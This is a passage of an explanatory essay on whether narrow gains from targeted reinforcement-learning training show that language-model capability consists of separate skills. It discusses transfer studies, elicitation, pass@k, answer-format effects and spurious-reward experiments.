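# Do narrow skill gains from targeted training show that AI capability is built from separate skills?

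## Targeted training, transfer and the three views of capability

Targeted training is meant to improve a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at one task or one kind of task. The gains are often large, and they have fed a disagreement about what AI capability consists of. Some people think it consists of separate skills that developers train one at a time. Others think a single general competence underlies most of what a model does. A third view is that capability is a collection of smaller parts that many tasks share. Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on which view is right, because if every skill has to be trained separately, learning one doesn't help with the next.

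*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a Microsoft Research paper by Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes a clear case of targeted training improving a narrow skill. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine its output), to haggle. In a simulated marketplace, the model buys on someone's behalf from a seller who opens with a bad price. Each side has a private limit, and the model's score is the share of the gap between the two limits that it wins for its buyer. If the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a deal at $70 scores 0.75. The model averaged 0.174 before training, equivalent to paying about $93 in this example, and 0.838 after training, or about $66. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 scored 0.727 on the same task, though the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985.

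So the training worked, at least for haggling in that marketplace. The model may have learned a routine that suits only this game, a grasp of price bargaining that applies anywhere, or a still wider ability to pursue a goal against resistance. Any of these would raise the marketplace score, so we need tests on other tasks to tell them apart. The results we should expect from those tests depend on what training does to a model.

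### From text prediction to rewards

A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. A model with only this training is a base model. It has learned many facts and styles, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another exam question. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka still calls this stage the required foundation for everything after it.

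In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate written example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates this stage to about 2022, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. According to Karpathy, labs added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as another major stage in 2025. In RLVR, the model attempts a task and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, so nobody has to write example answers.

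A single maths problem shows how an RLVR update works. Pencils come in packs of 12 at $3 a pack; what do 60 pencils cost? The answer is $15. Thinking Machines Lab, a company that provides tools for training models, uses grade-school problems of this sort to teach a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. One solution multiplies 60 by 3 and arrives at $180. Another works out that 60 pencils make five packs and arrives at $15. Suppose two of the eight end in $15. A checking program compares each final number with the stored answer and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", its reward minus the average reward of the group:

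$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} r_j$$

The average is 0.25, so the two correct attempts get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The algorithm shifts the weights a little to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. After many such updates on different problems, the model finds the five packs more often.

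The original form of GRPO also divides this difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, skip that step and use the plain difference above. Hua and colleagues used PPO, an older method that replaces the group average with a second network's estimate of the expected reward.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In interviews for the research group Epoch AI, people in the industry told Barber and Denain that developers want the model to solve a task at least 2 or 3% of the time before they train on it. Hua and colleagues ran into this limit because their starting model almost never opened with a low offer. Reinforcement learning alone brought no improvement in one of their two price-bargaining games, the one built from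 Craigslist listings. They therefore used SFT first for both games, so that low opening offers appeared often enough for rewards to strengthen them. By the end of training, 78% of the buyer's opening offers were below its target price, up from 3%.

The update also reinforces every step in a successful attempt, which is how it can affect other tasks. In the solution that reached $15, the model converted pencils into packs before using the price, and perhaps checked the result at the end. The update makes those steps more probable along with the answer, by changing weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Mehta and Chen point out that in programming, when an attempt succeeds because the model wrote its own test and caught a mistake, the update strengthens the testing as well as the repair. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes models under RLVR learning to break problems into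 intermediate calculations. Such a habit could help with very different problems, or the model might use it only on the sort of problem where it learned it.

### Environments

A maths problem needs only a question and an answer key, but booking a flat or closing a month's accounts takes many steps, each of which changes what the model sees next. For such work, developers build environments, which are simulated settings, such as a web shop or a terminal, where a model acts and receives a score. Barber and Denain's examples include a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. The environment determines which actions are possible and what effects they have. A task adds an instruction and a grader, and one copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

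Mehta and Chen, who work for Surge AI, trained an open Nvidia model on requests inside simulated companies, using tasks that Surge had built. On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks from another group, the model's pass rate rose with training from 14.8% to 27.5%. In one task, the model had to send statements to clients with outstanding balances, following the firm's standard policy, which was in an e-mail and set a minimum balance. Before training, the model never opened the inbox. It assumed standard practice and sent two statements, one to a client below the minimum. After training, it read the e-mail and sent one statement. Across the whole benchmark, the share of tasks in which the model never looked at the inbox or the chat channel fell from 74.3% to 41.2%. The training rewards had favoured looking up rules, because an attempt that broke a rule scored zero or less, and checking first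 made breaking one less likely.

Companies now build training environments for particular lines of work. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 such companies, and reported that copies of websites often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, in fields such as customer support, accounting and healthcare administration. Barber and Denain report that individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Customers may be buying these products to add skills one at a time, or they may equally be hoping that a model with enough varied practice will cope with jobs nobody simulated.

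### Transfer

Transfer is the gain or loss in performance on untrained tasks caused by training on another task. To measure it, researchers test the model on the same untrained tasks, with the same settings, before and after training, and subtract the first score from the second. A task is in-domain if it is the kind the model trained on, even if the particular questions are new, and out-of-domain otherwise. For the marketplace model, a haggling scenario with a new item and new price limits is in-domain, while a job interview is out-of-domain.

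The marketplace model shows all three possible outcomes. Its score on the Craigslist game rose from 0.318 to 0.502, which is positive transfer. Its score on a game about dividing camping supplies went from 0.476 to 0.464, a difference no larger than the usual variation between repeated runs, so there was no detectable transfer. Its score in a negotiation over the terms of a job fell from 0.479 to 0.371, which is negative transfer, because practice in the marketplace made the model worse at a different task. Averaging can hide these differences, as the mean change over the five games that the model had not trained on was +0.001.

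*Gym-V* (2026), a study of models that train on visual puzzles and games, traces the worst cases of negative transfer to a default strategy that works in the training tasks but is wrong in the new ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that large gains in mathematics did not guarantee gains in other domains for models trained on mathematics.

The line between in-domain and out-of-domain is partly a matter of choice. Hua and colleagues count Craigslist and the marketplace as two domains, with different interfaces and counterparts. Under a looser classification, both would be price haggling, and the positive transfer would count as an in-domain gain. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, proposes dropping the two categories and asking how far from its training a model still performs well. The categories remain useful as shorthand if readers check which tasks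 each study put in them.

### Three views of capability

On the separate-skills view, each ability needs its own training, and improving one does little for the rest. After the marketplace training, a model should score about the same as before on any untrained task, whether that is buying a used bicycle or adding fractions. The program AlphaGo fits this view. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out, it was superhuman at the board game go and useless for anything else.

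The opposite view, general competence, holds that one underlying ability drives performance on most tasks, so raising it improves them all. If the marketplace training raised that ability, the model should do better on both the bicycle and the fractions. If neither improves, someone who holds this view can still say that the training improved one task without raising the general ability. Epoch AI's example for this view is the early large language models, which overtook specialised programs on many language tasks through text prediction alone.

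On the shared-parts view, tasks draw on overlapping component skills, and training on one task helps another to the extent that they share those skills. A model trained to make a low opening offer and concede slowly should get better at negotiating the bicycle purchase, which calls for the same skills, but its performance on fractions should not change. Some people who commission training tasks seem to work on this assumption. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and "leverage common skills".

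Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Andrew Ng, in the newsletter piece *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, describes improving models as piecemeal and laborious, with many simulated environments for narrow sets of tasks, but grants that the models generalise to a limited degree. The views overlap because transfer is a matter of degree. Marketplace training raised the marketplace score by 0.664 and the Craigslist score by 0.184, a little over a quarter as much. That is more transfer than strictly separate skills would produce, but rather less than we would expect from one bargaining ability that serves both games equally. The drop in the job negotiation also fits poorly with the separate-skills view, since training should not have affected a wholly separate skill at all.

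A model may also fit one view in some areas and another elsewhere. Its price games may share most of their parts, while its arithmetic uses different ones. The fit may also change as training broadens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for something like this in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of fiction, and improving at that fiction helped little with other kinds of text. Generalisation came with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sweep of the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as labs move from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks, and says that Anthropic builds training environments to produce generalisation rather than to cover specific skills. He has a commercial interest in this forecast, and it may be wrong. If it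 is right, though, an experiment that trains on one narrow dataset and finds no transfer is weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of different tasks.

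## The argument from narrow gains to separate skills

Amodei's explanation of why Anthropic builds environments was an answer to Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster interviewing him, who had looked at the same kind of spending and drawn a gloomier conclusion. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asks why labs would pay a whole supply chain of companies to teach models to use a browser or Excel if those models were close to learning as people do. Nobody rehearses every program they might ever need before starting an office job. In steps, the argument goes like this:

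1. AI labs pay to train particular skills into their models, such as navigating a web browser, building a financial model in Excel and making slides.
2. If models could learn such skills on the job, as people do, or were about to, this training would be pointless.
3. The labs know their own models well and do not spend money on pointless training.
4. So models cannot learn as people do, and will not do so soon.
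5. So a model's capability is a collection of separate skills.

Patel stops at step 4, which he takes to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could automate 95% of knowledge work, is not imminent. He never states step 3, but he relies on it when he infers what the labs expect of their models from what they buy. Other people conclude step 5 from the same facts. It would follow from step 4 only if anything that learns less well than a person had to keep its skills separate, and step 4 gives no reason to believe that.

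Patel's clearest example is robotics. With very little practice, a person can do useful work by steering today's robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. But developers still have to go into a thousand different homes to teach a model to pick up dishes or fold laundry. He also argues that a lab expecting to automate AI research soon wouldn't need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides. This is less convincing, since the lab may have customers who want slides this year.

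### Experts, students and practice

Patel took part of his case from Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of Zyphra, a company that develops open-source models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge compares the current training effort to expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this infection". Labs now pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate them. Millidge thinks the need for so much expert effort means models "still lack the critical core of learning". This moved him slightly towards expecting AGI later.

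Millidge's main evidence is a comparison of two open models. Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data, because Qwen3 was trained on a great deal of material resembling the benchmarks, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. He compares Qwen3 to a child coached for one exam since birth, and Llama 2 to a child from the jungle who does much worse on the exam despite having equal aptitude. He says he is fairly sure from experience that data explains the difference, but has no detailed evidence. To test this, he proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same computing power, to see where the gains come from.

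Patel later ran a study along these lines with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared datasets and architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training, text prediction, than architecture did. That supports Millidge on the importance of data. But Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-generated text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. So the comparison with expert systems doesn't fit the first stage well. It fits better in the later stages, where labs buy expert examples and environments. Even there, training on one set of tasks can change what a model does in others, as Mehta and Chen found with office work, whereas a rule in an expert system applies only to the cases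 it describes.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a different comparison in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. Two students take up competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve algorithmic puzzles. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second student will have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are more extreme versions of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations on them.

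Sutskever was trying to explain why a model that does well on hard tests can also get stuck on simple work. When asked to fix a bug, it introduces another, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first. He suspects that developers, perhaps without meaning to, choose training tasks that will raise test scores, and that the resulting skill does not carry over to other tasks as it would in a person.

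Anyone who does so well after only 100 hours of practice must have had some ability to begin with, which Sutskever calls the "it" factor. The other student may be just as gifted and have practised longer. So the story is a good reason not to infer general ability from a score that took enormous practice, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. Sutskever's further claim, that models generalise dramatically worse than people, needs other evidence, such as the two alternating bugs.

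Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, comes closest to the separate-skills view. He thinks models become good at whatever they get to practise, rather than accumulating a single general ability. He points out that their abilities are uneven, since a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still keep losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes one engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If this kind of training improved skills well beyond its target, Reed would expect the labs to have demonstrated it by now. He complains that when Patel pressed Amodei on this point, Amodei kept returning to the analogy with GPT-2.

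The lack of a public demonstration is some evidence for separate skills, since the labs have every reason to publish one. Uneven performance is weaker evidence, because a model with strong general ability and very unequal practice would also perform unevenly, just as a good lawyer may be hopeless at chess. Mechanize's working method is consistent with either view. Reed notes that the company appears to share Amodei's expectation that enough such tasks will lead to generalisation, though Reed himself is unconvinced.

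### History, structure and learning

The claim that a model's skills are separate could be about history, structure or learning. For a model that is good with both Excel and web browsers, the claim about history is that it became good with each because developers trained it on tasks in that program. The claim about structure is that the two skills work independently inside the finished model, so changing the weights behind one would leave the other intact. The claim about learning is that the model cannot pick up an unfamiliar program, such as a firm's own accounting software, unless a developer trains it on that program.

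Any of these can be true without the others. A person may learn Spanish and Portuguese in separate courses and still use much of the same vocabulary and grammar for both, so skills learned separately can share a structure. A model might use one set of weights for everything it does and still learn nothing lasting from a month in an office, because its weights stay fixed after release. And a developer might train a model to use Excel to save time, even if the model could have worked it out without that training.

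The labs' spending best supports the claim about history. If a lab buys 500 Excel tasks, trains on them and sees its Excel score jump, the training very probably caused the jump, though we don't know whether other training could have produced the same gain. The spending is only indirect evidence about learning. Labs have test results that outsiders never see, so their apparent expectations deserve some weight, but a lab hoping for generalisation would buy much the same things as one that had given up on it. The spending is almost no evidence about structure, because an Excel task costs the same whether the resulting skill has its own weights or shares them with other skills. We need transfer tests or experiments on the network itself to settle that question.

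The pattern of which skills improve is better evidence than the spending. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asked why models had improved much more slowly at computer use, meaning the operation of ordinary websites and programs, than at coding and maths. It is easy to verify whether an order went through, but he suggested that it is hard to give models enough practice. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of a software project, but Amazon will block a thousand bots that try to rehearse its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour.

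If a single general competence drove performance on most tasks, we would expect computer use to have improved along with coding. The slower progress in computer use therefore counts somewhat in favour of separate skills, but Patel mentions other causes that weaken this evidence. The first stage of training includes much less good visual material than text. An hour of video also takes up about a million tokens, which quickly fills the context window, the limited amount of material a model can take into account at once.

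### What a large gain can tell us

Some invented numbers show how little a gain on the trained task reveals. Suppose that someone gives the separate-skills view and the general-competence view a probability of 50% each, ignoring the shared-parts view for simplicity. They then hear that a model improved greatly on a task after training on it. If skills are separate, that result was very likely, say 0.95. If there is a general competence, it was nearly as likely, say 0.90, because a generally competent model should also improve at what it practises. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

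$$P(\text{separate}\mid\text{gain}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

The news has raised their confidence from 50% to about 51%. A larger gain would not change it more unless one of the views predicts large gains more strongly than the other.

Suppose they hear instead that the model did not improve at all on related tasks that it had not trained on. The separate-skills view makes this likely, say 0.8, and the general-competence view makes it unlikely, say 0.2:

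$$P(\text{separate}\mid\text{no change}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

Now they are at 80%. If the related tasks had improved, the same assumptions would have taken them down to 20%. The untrained task is the informative one, so in the negotiation study by Hua and colleagues, the changes on Craigslist and in the job negotiation are better evidence of what the model learned than the much larger gain in the marketplace.

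However, the untrained task must be able to show an improvement. If the model already scored near the maximum on it, or if the test had so few questions that noise would hide a real gain, "no change" would be quite likely on the general-competence view too. If that probability is 0.6 instead of 0.2, the probability of separate skills falls from 80% to 57%. "No change" would also be likely on that view if the "related" task is not really related, since even people with a lot of general ability don't get better at everything when they practise one thing.

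### Skill and intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet gave a more principled version of this point in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at new tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. With enough data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task, so its skill level does not show how well it learns.

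We take strong chess play in a person as a sign of wider abilities because the player had to learn the game in a limited time with whatever general abilities they had. A chess program can play just as well without those abilities, and AlphaGo did the same in go.

Two language models could start with the same knowledge and both score 90% on a test, even though one needed a million practice problems and the other needed a hundred. Sutskever's two students differ in the same way. On Chollet's definition, the second model is more intelligent for this kind of task, but the test score alone wouldn't show this.

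A high score does not show that a model is generally able, because the developer may have trained it on a million practice problems. High scores on every test don't show this either, since a developer could have trained for all of them at once, as in what Epoch AI calls a "contingent" world. But heavy training doesn't show that the model lacks general ability, because the developer may have used a million problems where a hundred would have been enough. When problems are plentiful and a release date is approaching, developers have little reason to find the minimum. To find out whether the model needed that much practice, someone has to give it a new task and a small amount of experience, then see how well it does.

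### Training once or learning on the job

Labs also have an economic reason to train a skill into a model that is already good at learning. If a model needs an hour to learn a spreadsheet program, and ten million users each start with a fresh copy, the copies spend ten million hours learning the same thing. Training the skill in advance costs far less, even if the training is very wasteful.

Patel anticipates this reply and partly accepts it. He agrees that it makes sense to build in fluency with common tools like browsers and terminals, and he thinks that sharing knowledge across copies will be one of the great advantages of AGI. This concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that labs would buy Excel training with probability 0.95 if their models learned poorly, and with probability 0.1 if they learned well, because the training would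 then be nearly pointless. Starting from even odds, the purchases would make poor learning 90% likely. But if labs would buy the training with probability 0.8 even for models that learned well, because training once is cheap, the same purchases would make poor learning only 54% likely. The argument therefore depends largely on the claim in step 2 that the training would be "pointless" for models that learned well.

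Patel answers that people underrate how many skills are specific to one company or workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thinks this reply misses why employers value human workers. He argues that it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. Tasks change from day to day, and a person can learn a new one from a colleague's comments.

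This argument is better than the one about Excel, because training a model once on a skill saves nothing when the skill is useful in only one place. It also relies on what models fail to learn at work rather than on what labs choose to buy. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only the claim about learning, because a model that can't learn to recognise this lab's macrophages may still use the same internal mechanisms for everything it already does.

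People who expect models to get around the problem often point to the context window, because a model can learn from material placed there without any change to its weights. Amodei told Patel in an interview that models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens. Patel notes that new employees often take six months or more to become productive, and that optimists hope a context window could hold six months of that experience. He doubts that this will scale, because the memory required grows with every token.

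The alternative is to change the weights after release, and so far that has taken enormous amounts of data. The code-completion model Cursor Tab learns from its users, but it uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn a single task, predicting which suggestions programmers will accept. Repeated small updates can also make a model lose general abilities it had learned earlier. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, has seen this begin after hundreds of small updates by SFT, according to Zhang (张) in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a discussion that Patel hosted in September 2026. Updates by reinforcement learning preserve those abilities better but add little new knowledge.

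The newsletter Interconnects argues that the main flaw in an earlier version of Patel's argument is the wish to make language models more like people. This objection has some merit, because a system can be useful across a wide range of tasks without learning any of them as a person would. In that case, step 4 would be true and models would still keep taking over work. But the objection doesn't solve the problem for the biologist, whose lab needs the task done and has no large dataset to train a model on.

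### Changes of mind in 2026

Millidge now appears less worried about generalisation than his comparison with expert systems would suggest. In the September 2026 discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical obstacle might have prevented superintelligence by 2036. Millidge described models that are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but never generalise to the real world. He called this unlikely and said that researchers already see that kind of generalisation from reinforcement learning in practice.

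Patel has changed his forecast much more sharply. In June, he still called it an open empirical question whether RLVR would generalise far enough. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away. In December 2025, he also thought it very implausible that an automated AI researcher could work out how to build AGI while lacking a child's basic learning abilities, a route he now finds likely.

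Patel's main reason comes from mathematics. AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in 88 hours, with little sign that it could ask deep questions of its own. He thinks AI research suits this kind of ability even better, because labs mostly want methods that raise a measurable score and care little for theory.

His opinion of current models has changed much less. Later in November, Patel described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, even though it is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. So he now thinks that models learn poorly but that superintelligence could come soon. Both can be true because a narrow model could still be good at AI research, and that research could produce a successor that learns well. The first model's skills wouldn't have to transfer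 to one another.

Reed, who in May cited Patel as an ally, rejects this route. He argues that automated researchers confined to a data centre would lack practice material for most tasks, because nobody has recorded the steps involved in closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group. He also argues that they could not tell which of two learning methods was better without trying both on a varied set of real problems. Patel has replied to a similar objection that good general tests already exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen.

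## What changes in a model when one score rises

A score can rise because training built the skill, as the argument from narrow gains assumes, or for other reasons. Suppose that targeted training raises a model's score on problems like the one about 60 pencils in packs of 12 from 20% to 70%. Perhaps the model often found the correct answer, $15, before but wrote it in a form that the checking program missed, and it has now learned the answer format. Perhaps it could already convert pencils into packs but did so in only one attempt out of five, and the training made it reliable, which researchers call elicitation. It may have learned a new fact or procedure, such as how to work out the number of packs. It may have already known how to divide and how to multiply, and learned to do one after the other. Or it may be exploiting a quirk of the test, for example by recalling answers to problems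 that were in its training text.

Each of these would produce the same 50-point gain. To find out which of them happened, an experimenter has to look beyond the score.

### Answer format

A model that has learned only a format is no better at maths than before, so its gain is not evidence for any of the three views. The gain can easily be mistaken for evidence, though, because it looks like a new skill on the trained task. If similar checking programs score other tests, those scores rise too, which looks like transfer.

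Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much false transfer this produces. The study gave multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science to four pairs of models, each with about seven billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR on maths. Asked for a runner's average speed, one base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while its trained version put the letter B in a box, the usual format for maths answers. A scoring program that looked only for boxes marked the base model wrong. Over 500 questions from the same benchmark, that program measured a gain of 30.6 points from training, while a program that also read answers in the text measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

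Across all the comparisons with a clear gain, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the apparent transfer came from format. Lyu chose which scoring programs to use on these tests, so the figure isn't a correction to anyone's published results. It may not hold for larger models either, since almost none of the gain came from format in one 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different recipe. Anyone who has kept a model's outputs can run the same check by scoring them again, without repeating the training.

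### Elicitation and repeated attempts

To detect elicitation, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is $1 - 0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 points, even though the model could already sometimes solve the problem. Pass@128 can rise by only about eight points because it was already close to 100%.

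In practice, nobody knows $p$. Researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of four attempts is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 0.5. A test's score is the average over its problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to test whether RLVR extends what a model can solve. They compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models did better after RLVR when given a single attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds.

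Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level maths problems. At intervals, they tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
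| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 450 steps, the model was four times as likely to solve a training problem in one attempt, but it could solve slightly fewer of them within 256 attempts. The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems and only three on problems it hadn't trained on, so by then the model seems to have been learning mostly those particular training problems. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, the single-attempt score rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, but the model could already solve 96.2% of the set within 256 attempts before this training.

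A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems that the base model had solved. Of 25 grade-school problems that it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. A base model also gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it would solve everything. Pass@k is therefore informative only for numbers of attempts that someone could actually make.

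Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.4%. To find the specific changes behind the gain, they first forced the base model to open with the word "Alright", as most of the trained model's responses did. This recovered 35% of the gain without any training. They then let the base model write the text but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different tokens. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

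So the training changed rather little, but the changes depended on context. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points more than halved the base model's score. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts (pass@256), about six points more than the trained model. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but could have been chance. The trained model's responses had become much more alike, which may be why its pass@256 didn't improve. An unchanged pass@256 is therefore good evidence that much of a gain is elicitation, but it doesn't prove that the model learned nothing.

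### One problem, or random rewards

If a model already has an ability, very little training might be enough to bring it out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* by running RLVR repeatedly on a single problem, which was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a lot of maths, could do nearly all of the problem and often got only the final cube root wrong. Training on this one problem raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 74.0%, while training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%.

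Scores also rose on topics unrelated to sails, with number theory going from 24.2% to 79.0%. A problem about wind pressure can't teach number theory, so most of that ability must have been in the model already. Some of the gain came from format, since the untrained model sometimes repeated text without giving an answer. When the researchers set the "correct" answer to 929725, the model never produced it and so never earned a reward, but the score still reached 64.4%. They attribute such gains to a part of the training objective that encourages varied output and works without any reward. With Llama-3.2-3B, training on the single problem added only five points, and training on the full set of 1,209 added 2.4.

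In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the problems but changed the reward. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding attempts at random raised its score by 21.4 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. But random and wrong-label rewards did little for Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models, and sometimes made them worse. The team also repeated the one-problem experiment on other families and often found no gain.

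Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. GRPO limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argue that this limit introduces a bias, so that even random rewards push the model towards what it already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math tended to write its reasoning as a computer program, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

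On this account, training elicited a useful habit, but writing code more often can explain only part of the gain. Even if every answer had contained code and 60.9% of them had been right, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, about half of the actual gain.

Some of the remaining gain may come from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a test in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to supply the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text for 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8%, so the Qwen model had very probably seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random rewards prompt Qwen models to retrieve stored answers. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the alternatives,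 which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this if recall explained much of the MATH-500 gain.

Memory may not fully explain the gains either. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a way that random rewards could help even without leaked test problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspect ordinary measurement error, because several reinforcement learning papers, including the one that reported these gains, give the base model lower scores than official or standardised tests do. The cause is still disputed, but there is more agreement that the result depends on what the model learned earlier. In a particularly clean test from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of earlier training, learned from exactly the same attempts and random rewards but improved by different amounts.

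A gain from recalled answers would disappear on new problems. Such a gain is no evidence for separate skills, because recalling an answer isn't a skill at maths, though a critic could mistake it for a very narrow one. An experimenter can detect recall by using problems written after the model's training data ended, or by asking the model to complete test questions from their openings. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends a control run with random rewards. If the control gains nearly as much as the real training, the model learned little from the rewards for correct answers.

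### New procedures and new combinations

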